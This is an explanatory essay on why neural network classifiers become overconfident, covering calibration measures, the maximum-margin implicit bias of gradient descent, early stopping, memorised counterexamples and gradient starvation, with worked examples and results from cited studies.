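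Within most model families, the older pattern held in weaker form, with larger models being more accurate but having somewhat higher calibration error. Longer pretraining had the same effect. For one BiT model, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. The pattern did not hold between families. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining explained those differences, so Minderer and colleagues suspected the architecture, though they had no experiment that isolated it.

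They also found that how calibration is measured can reverse its apparent relation to accuracy. After the same correction for average overconfidence, more accurate BiT models looked better calibrated with one number of bins and worse calibrated with another. ECE is biased upward, and this bias grows with the number of bins and is larger for less accurate models. Claims that more accurate networks are slightly better or worse calibrated therefore deserve little weight unless they hold for several ways of binning.

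### Where image classifiers stand now

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, tested 326 models on ImageNet. More accurate models tended to have lower calibration error, the reverse of the 2017 trend. But the correlation was not statistically significant, and it had opposite signs for convolutional networks and transformers. The paper also repeated older comparisons with similar sets of models and reproduced most of the older findings. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore seems to come from which models each group tested.

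Their results give little support to the suspicion about architecture. Convolutional networks and transformers of similar size had almost the same calibration error, 0.0048 and 0.0046. The amount of training data made a clearer difference. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, had an error of 0.0026, against 0.0048 for those trained on the standard version, and transformers showed nearly the same drop. (These figures combine ECE with a class-by-class measure, so they are much smaller than plain ECE and not comparable with it.)

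This seems to conflict with the 2021 study, in which BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million and on 300 million images were equally well calibrated. But the most precise figures in that study were measured after correcting for average overconfidence. More data might reduce average overconfidence without changing the rest of the error.

Like plain ECE, the measure that Hesse and colleagues used doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, looked at the direction of the error in a much smaller sample of six models. The older ones (a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer) tended towards overconfidence on ImageNet. The three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were noticeably underconfident. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038).

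The study does not establish why, because the newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining data and training recipe, and Hekler and colleagues did not separate these factors. They did find one clue when they fine-tuned four of the models on collections of between 780 and about 109,000 medical scans and photographs, then distorted the skin photographs to make them harder to classify. Calibration error rose together with classification error in all the models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whereas on ImageNet the newer models' calibration error had fallen as distortions made the images harder. Hekler and colleagues concluded that the ImageNet behaviour came from the training method, in particular from heavy pretraining on similar images.

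A current image classifier may therefore be overconfident or underconfident, and its age and accuracy are not enough to tell which. Underconfidence is hard to reconcile with a general account in which SGD always leaves confidence too high. Such an account has to allow for training recipes that lower confidence.

All of these figures come from test images collected together with the training images. When new images come from a different source, confidence usually rises relative to accuracy. Even on ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected by closely following the original procedure, the ECE of the three older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The ECE of the three underconfident models fell by 0.022 to 0.037 because the shift towards overconfidence cancelled part of their underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same cancellation in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned against interpreting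 it as better calibration.

### The same network on old and new images

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate a cause. *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, a 2022 paper by Michael Carrell and three colleagues, describes a more controlled experiment that tests whether overconfidence depends on reusing training examples.

The experiment needed far more images than the usual datasets contain, so the researchers used CIFAR-5m, a set of about six million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. An image generator produced the images, and a separate network labelled them. The task was to tell cars from trucks. In one condition, training passed 100 times over the same 10,000 images. In the other, each of the 100 passes used 10,000 new images. Both conditions processed a million images, counting repeats. The researchers left out data augmentation, the random cropping,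 flipping or recolouring that makes a repeated image look slightly different each time.

Before about step 1,000, a small ViT trained on reused images had an ECE below 0.05 on both the training images and new ones, even though it still misclassified more than 20% of the new ones. The two ECEs separated at around that step. Most of the confidences had moved to 0.9 or above, and the ECE on new images was rising while the error rate on them was still falling. By about step 4,000, the error rate and ECE on the training images were both close to zero, and the ECE on new images was close to the error rate on them.

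The network that memorised the blurry photographs also ended with every confidence close to 1. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore near zero on the training images, which it classifies perfectly, and about equal to its error rate on new images.

With fresh images, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to nearly zero on both sets and stayed there. It was at most 0.05 on new images over a wide range of error rates.

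The comparison also shows that a small training set does not cause overconfidence by itself. The two conditions are equivalent during the first pass, when every image is new, and can differ only once images repeat. Having few images then makes the outcome worse. Across runs that reused between 500 and 10,000 images, ECE rose almost linearly with the final error rate on new images. The paper reports similar patterns with all ten classes of CIFAR-5m and 25,000 training images.

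### Two empirical claims and their exceptions

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* draws two general claims from these runs, which covered six kinds of network, some trained with SGD and others with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. According to the first claim, networks trained with cross-entropy are usually close to calibrated on their own training set, even while they still misclassify many of its examples. The other claim limits how much worse calibration can be on new data:

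| test ECE − training ECE | ≤ | test error − training error |.

Under this claim, a network that misclassifies 2% of its training images and 12% of new ones should have ECEs on the two sets that differ by at most 0.10. If both claims hold, a network that classifies new images about as well as its training images must also be nearly calibrated on the new ones. More data, stronger augmentation and heavier weight decay would then all improve calibration by narrowing the difference between the two error rates.

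Neither claim is universally true, according to the paper. It does not define which settings count as usual or how close to zero the training ECE has to be, and it leaves the exact scope to later work.

The inequality is nearly trivial for networks that have fitted their training set completely. Their training error and training ECE are both near zero, so it means only that the test ECE is no larger than the test error. That must be true of any network whose confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, because confidence cannot exceed 1. The inequality is more informative earlier in training, when it does not follow from arithmetic alone. It is also only an upper limit, so a network with a large gap between training and test error may still be well calibrated on new data.

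*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked small networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that ECE on the training images started low, peaked in the middle of training and then fell again. The 2022 paper had found that calibration on the training set lasted "throughout the entire trajectory" in its own runs, but it did not in these networks. Near-zero training error still went with near-zero training ECE.

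The gap in ECE between training and test images appeared again, most sharply with Muon, a recent optimiser that evens out the size of its updates across directions. With Muon, training ECE fell almost to zero, while test ECE stayed high.

Morosini and colleagues also found that the choice of optimiser affects how overconfident a network becomes. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for at most 10,000 steps. With SGD, its error rate on test images was 24.8% and its ECE 0.081. With SAM, a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, the error rate was 15.0% and the ECE 0.020. The lower error rate accounts for only part of the improvement, since the ECE fell by three quarters and the error rate by two fifths. These are small networks on one dataset, but the results show that the loss and the data alone do not determine the amount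 of overconfidence.

Outside classification, *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven released models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images and estimate their own uncertainty for each pixel. All were overconfident wherever the true shape was available. The researchers then trained the part of a model that outputs confidence until its training loss was as low as it could go. That part was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames. Because the loss could go no lower, more training could not have fixed the overconfidence.

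More passes over the data do not always worsen calibration. Hesse and colleagues compared three versions of a modern training recipe that includes data augmentation. The versions with 300 and 600 passes had lower calibration errors (0.0026 and 0.0030) than the one with 100 passes (0.0048), possibly because augmentation alters the images each time, so the network sees less exact repeats.

According to Nakkiran and colleagues, developers of image classifiers often keep training while the loss on held-out data rises, because accuracy is still improving, whereas those who pretrain language models stop before the loss rises.

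Overconfidence thus appears mainly between the training data and new data, and mostly when training passes many times over few examples.

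## Why gradient descent keeps raising confidence

Repeated passes over the same examples make a network overconfident because gradient descent keeps raising its confidence on examples it already classifies correctly. The increases get smaller and stop only when opposing updates from other examples cancel them. If the network can fit every training example, the increases never stop.

### The push on a correct answer

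The margin of an example is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. With two classes, a margin of *m* gives the correct class a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + *e^−m*). Since the slope of the loss for each logit is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome, each step pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 ÷ (1 + *e^m*), which is the probability still given to the wrong class. The strength falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.12 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10, but it never reaches zero.

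A misclassified example pushes much harder than a correctly classified one. At a margin of −5 the strength is 0.993, about the same as 148 examples at a margin of 5 combined. Conflicting labels therefore hold confidence down, as they did for the blurry photographs.

If the training data are separable, some weights *v* of a linear classifier classify every example correctly, giving each a positive margin. From any weights, a small step in the direction of *v* raises every margin and so lowers the loss on every example. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite weights. Yet gradient descent with small enough steps always drives the slope of a smooth loss toward zero. Here the slope can approach zero only if every margin grows without limit, so the weights must grow without limit too.

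### Logarithmic growth towards the maximum margin

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow and where they point. Their theorem covers linear classifiers trained on separable data with a fixed, small enough step size and no penalty on the weights. After *t* steps the weights are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* ln *t* + *ρ*(*t*).

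Here *ŵ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder *ρ*(*t*) stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the rest it grows no faster than ln ln *t*. The direction of the weights therefore converges to that of *ŵ*, the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Neither the starting point nor the step size changes this limit. Theorists call this tendency towards wide margins an implicit bias because it comes from the training algorithm rather than from any term in the loss.

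Once a margin *m* is large, the gradient of the loss with respect to it has size about *e^−m*. Each further unit of margin therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before, so the margin grows logarithmically with training time.

The same exponential explains the direction of the weights. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 20 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 8. If the weights double, the margins become 10 and 16, and the ratio rises to about 400. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to determine almost every step, and the boundary moves away from them.

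The training loss falls roughly like 1/*t*, but the error in direction shrinks only like 1/ln *t*, so halving the error can require squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, found that the direction becomes roughly right much sooner than this rate suggests. In simulations on two datasets, the direction settled early while the weight vector kept getting longer. Bao also proved a faster rate for rough agreement with *ŵ*, but only for the closely related exponential loss and not for arbitrarily close agreement.

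In a linear classifier, the direction of the weight vector determines the answers, and its length affects only the confidence. Late in training, gradient descent therefore mostly raises confidence.

### One feature, followed through training

Suppose a classifier must predict a label from one input feature *x*, and both the label and the feature are either +1 or −1. The feature agrees with the label in every training case but in only 90% of new cases. The classifier's logit is *wx*, where *w* is its only weight.

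Every training case has a margin of *w*, so the training loss is ln(1 + *e^−w*) and the push on *w* is 1 ÷ (1 + *e^w*). The calculation is easiest for gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where time *t* stands for the number of steps multiplied by their size. Then

d*w*/d*t* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e^w*), or (1 + *e^w*) d*w* = d*t*.

Integrating from *w* = 0 at time 0 gives

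*w* + *e^w* = *t* + 1.

After a while *e^w* is far larger than *w*, so *w* is close to ln *t*, which matches the theorem. The classifier's confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + *e^−w*) for every case, old or new.

| Time | Weight | Confidence | Training loss | Test error | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 103 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 10% | 0.47 |
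| 1,005 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10% | 0.69 |
| 10,007 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.92 |

The classifier's answers never change, so the test error stays at 10%. Training lowers both the training loss and the test loss until about time 10. After that, the training loss keeps falling and the test loss rises. By time 1,005 the test loss is 0.69, about the same as for a classifier that always gives both labels a probability of 0.5, even though this one is right in 90% of new cases.

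At time 10 the classifier is perfectly calibrated on new cases. It is underconfident by ten percentage points on the training cases, because it gets all of them right with a confidence of 0.90. Further training removes this underconfidence but makes the classifier overconfident on new cases. Gradient flow still works as intended, since it lowers the training loss at every moment.

A single counterexample in the training set would stop *w* from growing indefinitely. With 99 cases that agree and one that disagrees, their gradients cancel at a confidence of 0.99. If 10% disagreed, as 10% of new cases do, *w* would settle at 2.20 however long training lasted.

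A feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time has a 12% chance of matching it in every one of 20 training cases, and a 0.5% chance with 50 cases. Among 1,000 such features, about five should match the label in all 50 cases by luck. Separation is certain when the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as examples. A linear classifier can then fit any labels, including random ones.

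### Rising loss and falling error

In the one-feature example, the log loss on a misclassified new case is roughly the size of its negative margin, which grows like ln *t*. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers in general, showing that if the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows at least in proportion to ln *t*.

They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without a penalty on the weights and continued for 4,000 passes, long after it had fitted every training image.

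| Passes | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Training for eighty times as many passes only doubled the length of the last layer's weights, which is roughly consistent with logarithmic growth. The last 3,600 passes hardly changed the held-out error but raised the held-out loss by half. If nearly all of the final loss comes from the misclassified images, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

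Soudry and colleagues concluded from such results that engineers should watch the held-out error and not stop training when the held-out loss rises. They argued that the rise only reflects longer weights and that the model may still be improving. This is sound advice for anyone who needs only the model's answers, but it gives a worse model to anyone who uses the probabilities directly, because longer weights make them too extreme.

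### What stopping early can guarantee

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared stopping gradient descent early with running it forever. They assumed that the inputs are Gaussian and that a logistic model with unknown weights *w*\* generates the labels. The classifier can therefore represent the true probabilities exactly, unlike the logistic regression on overlapping classes.

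Overconfidence becomes a risk under two further conditions. First, the labels are noisy, so even the best classifier makes a fixed share of errors. Second, the inputs vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training examples, so the training set is separable even though new data are not.

Wu and colleagues define calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability for an input and the true probability. This is stricter than ECE. Lane's constant model, which always gives class 1 a probability of 0.6, has an ECE of zero. Its calibration error by the stricter measure is 0.09 if the true probability of class 1 is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.3 for the rest.

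The guarantee applies if training stops as soon as the training loss is no higher than the loss of the true weights *w*\* on the same examples. For problems with infinitely many features, the comparison is with a truncated version of *w*\*. As the number of training examples grows, the expected loss on new data then approaches the lowest possible value. The calibration error is at most half of the remaining excess loss, so it also goes to zero, and so does ECE.

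The proof works because training stops before the norm of the weights grows large. One step before stopping, their norm is at most twice that of the comparison weights. The same rule stops training at the right moment in the one-feature example, where the true weight of 2.20 has a training loss of 0.105 and gradient flow reaches that loss at about time 10.

Nobody can apply this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the true weights. The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists, but engineers have to look for it with held-out data.

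Without early stopping, the weights grow without limit as their direction settles, and the expected loss on new data tends to infinity. The calibration error stays above a positive constant that depends on how widely the true logits vary, not on the number of training examples. More data therefore does not help if the number of features grows with it.

A lower bound on the stricter measure may not hold for ECE. But here the confidence on almost every new input tends to 1, so ECE tends towards the error rate, as in the one-feature example, and the noise keeps the error rate above a fixed level.

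Training to the end can also make a classifier less accurate. Wu and colleagues studied problems in which the number of features grows slightly faster than the number of examples, *n*, and only a few features matter. Any classifier that fits every training label then has an error rate above the best possible one by at least a constant divided by √(ln *n*). Halving this bound would take *n*⁴ examples, a trillion instead of a thousand. Gradient descent stopped early needs far fewer examples. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the loss and the error rate on new data were low at intermediate times and rose once the classifier fitted the training set. The steady fall in error that Soudry and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be relied on when labels are noisy.

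Early stopping also acts much like a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Wu and colleagues proved that if the penalty weakens in proportion to 1/*t*, the weights at time *t* are always within 45 degrees of the penalised solution and between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long. This fits Guo and colleagues' earlier finding that weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet.

### Calibration and refinement reach their minima at different times

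Even with good held-out data, the point of lowest held-out loss is a compromise between calibration error and refinement error. In the 18-layer image classifier that Berta and colleagues tracked, calibration error reached its minimum while refinement error was still falling. They estimated calibration error after each pass as the most they could reduce held-out loss by multiplying all the logits by a single factor. For the published curves, they trained without weight decay to make the effect more visible, so the curves exaggerate the usual gap between the two minima.

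One explanation is that a network that separates the training set has to become very confident to stay calibrated on it. This makes the network overconfident on new images, although it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart. Experiments with weight decay, using two networks and three image datasets, compared stopping training at the lowest refinement error with stopping at the lowest held-out loss. The same confidence correction was applied afterwards in both cases, and stopping at the lowest refinement error usually gave a lower test loss.

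Berta and colleagues also analysed a linear classifier for two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape. Two numbers determine the quality of its probabilities. The confidence level measures how widely the logits spread and grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector. The expertise level measures only how closely the vector's direction matches that of the best classifier. The refinement error depends on the expertise level alone, and the calibration error is zero exactly when the two levels are equal.

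If the confidence level is twice the expertise level, every logit is twice as large as it should be. For example, a logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 when the true frequency is 0.88. No classifier can exceed the best classifier's expertise level, but on separable data the confidence level can grow without limit. Under this model, gradient descent without a penalty must therefore end in overconfidence on such data, however good the direction it finds.

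Calibration error and refinement error can reach their minima in either order. Berta and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on the weights, instead of the training time, and calculated where each error was lowest. As the penalty weakened, calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, as it did in their image classifiers. Refinement error reached its minimum first when there were a few informative features among many poor ones. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then correcting the confidence lowered the log loss by 2% in one worked case and by up to 25% in others.

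### Curvature and margins along the way

These theories mostly concern where training ends or should end, but Morosini and colleagues followed calibration throughout training. In networks with two hidden layers, they measured both expected calibration error (ECE) and the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. ECE on the training images and the largest curvature followed roughly the same pattern, rising and then falling. The correlation between the two, averaged over four learning rates, was 0.84 for SGD, 0.92 for SAM and 0.63 for Muon.

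At the end of training, the agreement between confidence and accuracy on the training images can be derived mathematically. When a network classifies every training image correctly, the accuracy in each bin is 1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is one minus the average confidence. Morosini and colleagues proved that this error lies between *Q*/*K* and (*K* − 1)*Q*, where *K* is the number of classes and *Q* is the average of *e*^−margin over the training images. With ten classes and margins of at least 10, ECE is at most about 0.0004.

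The curvature shrinks along with *Q*, as long as small changes in the weights do not move the logits too much. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the logit is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.09 when *p* is 0.9 to 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99.

The timing of the peak in training expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to explain. It comes in the middle of training, when the curvature is comparable to the inverse of the step size and the weights begin to oscillate. SAM kept the curvature lower than SGD did, but its training ECE peaked about as high, so low curvature alone is not enough to keep a network calibrated on its training set. Muon reduced the peak, and so did a variant of SGD that removes the directions of greatest curvature from each step.

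The networks in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* stayed nearly calibrated on their training images throughout training, but cross-entropy does not guarantee this. A proper loss favours calibrated probabilities at its minimum but does not require them earlier in training. In the one-feature example, the classifier at time 1 gets every training case right with a confidence of 0.61, so its training ECE is 0.39. The two papers used different networks and datasets, and their results do not show which difference matters. The explanation of overconfidence on new data requires only high confidence at the end of training, not a low training ECE midway.

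On new images, curvature still correlated strongly with ECE for SGD (0.97) and SAM (0.98), but not for Muon (−0.10) or AdamW (0.15), a version of Adam with weight decay. Muon produced unusually large margins on the training images, which explains its wide gap between training and test ECE. The theorem gives no useful limit in such cases, because a single new image with a margin of −5 adds 148 to the sum behind *Q*, while ECE cannot exceed 1.

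Muon does not always produce the worst calibration. In the 20-layer ResNet, its test ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.061 for AdamW and 0.081 for SGD. Adding loss penalties that favour more robust margins reduced Muon's ECE to 0.019. The evidence for the severe overconfidence that Morosini and colleagues attribute to Muon therefore comes mainly from the smaller networks.

### From linear models to deep networks

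The argument that the loss has no minimum applies almost unchanged to deep networks such as ResNets and transformers, because doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every logit. It fails only if a penalty or another constraint limits the last layer. The argument shows that higher confidence always lowers the training loss, but not how quickly gradient descent raises it.

Soudry and colleagues extended the full theorem to more than two classes, but only to some deep networks. In these networks, only one layer is still learning and the pattern of active and inactive units no longer changes. The theorem also covers the last layer of a network whose earlier layers have stopped changing, if their outputs make the classes linearly separable.

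More general results exist for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. In a three-layer network of this kind, doubling every weight makes the logits eight times as large, so confidence can rise quickly even while the weights grow slowly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the results on these networks. Once gradient flow brings the loss of such a network low enough, the loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction. That direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but it may not be even a local maximum.

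Many practical networks are not homogeneous. The shortcuts in a ResNet break this condition, as do the constants that most networks add in their later layers. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of ResNets as poorly understood. Bao lists extensions to transformers and to other optimisers, including Adam. These optimisers typically also lead to a maximum margin, but under a different measure of the weights' length.

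These results all concern the limit of endless training, but real training runs stop. Vardi notes that in some networks the starting weights still affect the solution when the loss has fallen to 10⁻¹⁰, although they have no effect in the limit.

The shape of the loss also matters. Morosini and colleagues repeated their experiments with a squared loss on the logits, with targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. (Squared loss is proper when applied to probabilities, but this squared loss on logits is not.) A network can reach these targets with finite weights, so nothing drives its logits towards infinity. With ten classes, a network that hits every target exactly has a softmax confidence of only 0.23, even though all its answers are right. The networks trained this way were severely underconfident.

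For confidence to grow without limit, the network must also be able to fit the training set completely and train on it many times. In a single pass over a very large dataset, each step uses examples the network has not had a chance to memorise, and every confident mistake on them pushes confidence back down.

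## Does SGD under-penalise some learned patterns?

Gradient descent keeps raising confidence because doing so keeps lowering the training loss. Overconfidence therefore seems to come from the loss and the finite training set, whereas the hypothesis about SGD is that the optimiser penalises some patterns too weakly. That hypothesis could mean three things.

- **Missing penalty:** the training data never contradict the pattern, so nothing pushes its weight down.
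- **Slow penalty:** some training examples contradict the pattern, but the optimiser is slow to act on them.
- **Preference:** several patterns fit the training data equally well, and the optimiser favours one that holds less well on new data.

These readings differ in what would happen if SGD were replaced with a perfect minimiser, which always reaches the lowest possible training loss. If the penalty is only slow to take effect, the perfect minimiser's model should be better calibrated on new data than SGD's. If the penalty is missing, its model should be worse calibrated, because fully minimising the training loss will push its predictions to certainty. If the problem is SGD's preference among solutions with equal training loss, the result depends on which of those solutions the perfect minimiser returns.

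### Twenty training cases

The earlier classifier, whose single feature agrees with the label in 90% of new cases, now has 20 training cases. If *k* of them contradict the feature, the weight that fits them best is ln((20 − *k*) ÷ *k*), which makes the confidence equal to the share of training cases that agree with the feature.

| Contradicting cases | Chance of such a training set | Best weight | Confidence | Accuracy on new cases |
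|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | infinite | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 27% | ln 19 = 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 29% | ln 9 = 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 19% | ln 5.67 = 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

If no training example contradicts a pattern, a model that perfectly minimises the training loss is certain of every answer and overconfident by ten percentage points. Gradient descent that stops early enough produces a less overconfident model.

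But chance does not cause overconfidence on average here. About 39% of training sets contain too few contradicting cases and 32% contain too many, yet the average confidence over all possible training sets is almost exactly 0.90.

The balance changes when a network has many features available, because some will match every training label by chance. With 20 cases, a feature unrelated to the label has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. When one does, no training case lowers its weight, although it is useless on new data.

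### Memorising the counterexamples

The two contradicting cases keep the weight *w* at the correct value only if the classifier cannot fit them another way. Large networks usually can, since they can fit even random labels. Suppose each of the two cases has a mark that occurs nowhere else, such as a scratch on one photograph. The classifier can give each mark its own weight *u*, so that the margin is *w* for the 18 agreeing cases and *u* − *w* for the two contradicting ones.

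As *u* grows, the contradicting cases push less hard against *w*. The pushes on *w* now cancel when *e^w* = 4 + √(16 + 9*e^u*), which gives the following values.

| Weight *u* of each mark | Weight *w* of the feature | Confidence on new cases | Training loss | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.93 | 0.168 | 0.331 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 0.96 | 0.073 | 0.365 |
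| 8 | 5.12 | 0.994 | 0.011 | 0.518 |

New cases do not carry the marks, so accuracy on them stays at 90%. Memorising the contradicting cases removes the evidence against the feature, so its weight grows again. The shortest weight vector that gives every case a margin of at least 1 has *w* = 1 and *u* = 2. By the maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues, *w* therefore grows like ln *t* after long training, just as it would without any contradicting cases.

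Something similar happens in real networks. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with SGD. After they cut the learning rate at pass 150, the average loss on test images and the expected calibration error (ECE) both rose. The loss rose only on misclassified images and kept falling on correctly classified ones. The network was becoming more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, which only infinitely large weights can minimise on such data.

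Endless training would raise such a network's ECE on new data to its error rate. So if overconfidence is explained as a penalty that SGD fails to apply, a perfect minimiser of the training loss does worse than SGD. A penalty is indeed missing, but it is missing from the training loss, so no optimiser can apply it.

### Far from the training data

The training data also provide no evidence against a pattern in places they don't cover. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of networks becomes arbitrarily confident there. These networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit has two linear pieces, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes the logits by a fixed linear formula within each.

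Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number *α* moves it outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of each class *k* is *α* · *s_k* + *a_k*, with a fixed slope *s_k* and constant *a_k*. The logit of the class with the largest slope therefore grows relative to the others in proportion to *α*. With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.2, the confidence is 0.88 at *α* = 10 and 0.99995 at *α* = 50.

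The theorem holds for almost every direction, however the network was trained, provided only that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in any region. It does depend on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points. These similarities fade with distance, so all the classes get nearly the same probability far from the data.

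The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range, but the effect still appears in practice. A ResNet that Hein and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed noise, though neither contains any of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

They then supplied the missing penalty by adding noise images to the training set and a loss term that penalised confidence on them. Average confidence on new noise images fell to 0.10, the lowest value possible with ten classes, so SGD could evidently reduce this confidence once the loss penalised it. Confidence on house numbers fell to 0.33, but on photographs from CIFAR-100 it hardly changed (0.764 before and 0.761 after). On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images it went from 0.949 to 0.946, while accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Overconfidence on images far from the training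 data and overconfidence on familiar kinds of images therefore seem to be partly separate problems.

### Is the penalty too slow?

In the one-feature example, slow optimisation causes underconfidence, the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. With two contradicting cases out of 20, the weight starts at zero and climbs towards ln 9, so stopping too soon leaves it too small. A slow penalty can cause overconfidence only if the weight first overshoots and then comes back slowly.

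Overshooting does happen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simple network with one part for a core feature, which determines the label, and another for a spurious feature, which merely tends to accompany it. Let *β^c* and *β^s* be the strengths of the core and spurious features, and *α* the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. At the start of training, the network learns the spurious feature faster exactly when

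*β^s*(2*α* − 1) > *β^c*.

If the spurious feature is 1.2 times as strong as the core feature, the network learns it faster at *α* = 0.95 but not at *α* = 0.90. When the network does learn the spurious feature faster, the expected loss on examples that contradict that feature rises from the start of training, because the optimiser makes the network's answers on them worse.

But cross-entropy corrects confident mistakes quickly, because misclassified examples produce much larger gradients than correctly classified ones. If the one-feature classifier has reached a confidence of 0.999 and 10% of the cases begin to contradict the feature, those cases together push the weight down about 110 times as hard as the rest push it up.

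A correction can take longer when there are several features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one way this happens. Suppose one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. Once the frequent feature classifies the examples correctly, the gradient of their loss shrinks, and the rarer feature gets little further training. If the frequent feature alone gives a margin of 5, the gradient for the rarer one is 0.0067 instead of 0.5, about 75 times smaller.

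The later theory of starvation weakens this apparent support for the slow-penalty reading, because it defines starvation at the minimum of the training loss rather than by learning speed. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), that loss includes a penalty on the weights, and one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the minimum. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength, using a linear approximation that applies to very wide networks, so even a perfect minimiser of that loss would starve the weaker feature.

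An experiment in the same paper used points in a plane. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could barely separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units classified them by horizontal position and ignored the vertical pattern. Training for longer, adding weight decay and switching from SGD to Adam all failed to help.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 cases with 300 features. One of these, the stable feature, always gives the correct label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label in 90% of training cases, and the other 298 are random noise. After 50,000 passes the training loss was about 10⁻⁹, which left very little to optimise, but the classifier still relied on the shortcut. On a test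 set where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of cases, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

Longer training did not help Morosini and colleagues either. They compared plain cross-entropy with a version that also penalised fragile margins and needed more computation per step. Giving plain cross-entropy extra steps to compensate did not close the gap, because its validation results were best well before 10,000 steps and then got worse.

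A perfect minimiser would therefore be more overconfident than SGD in the networks where overconfidence is severe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if SGD penalised some patterns too slowly. That explanation could still hold where examples never repeat, since lowering the loss on fresh examples also lowers the population loss. But the networks that *The Calibration Generalization Gap* trained on fresh images were nearly calibrated, so there was little overconfidence to explain.

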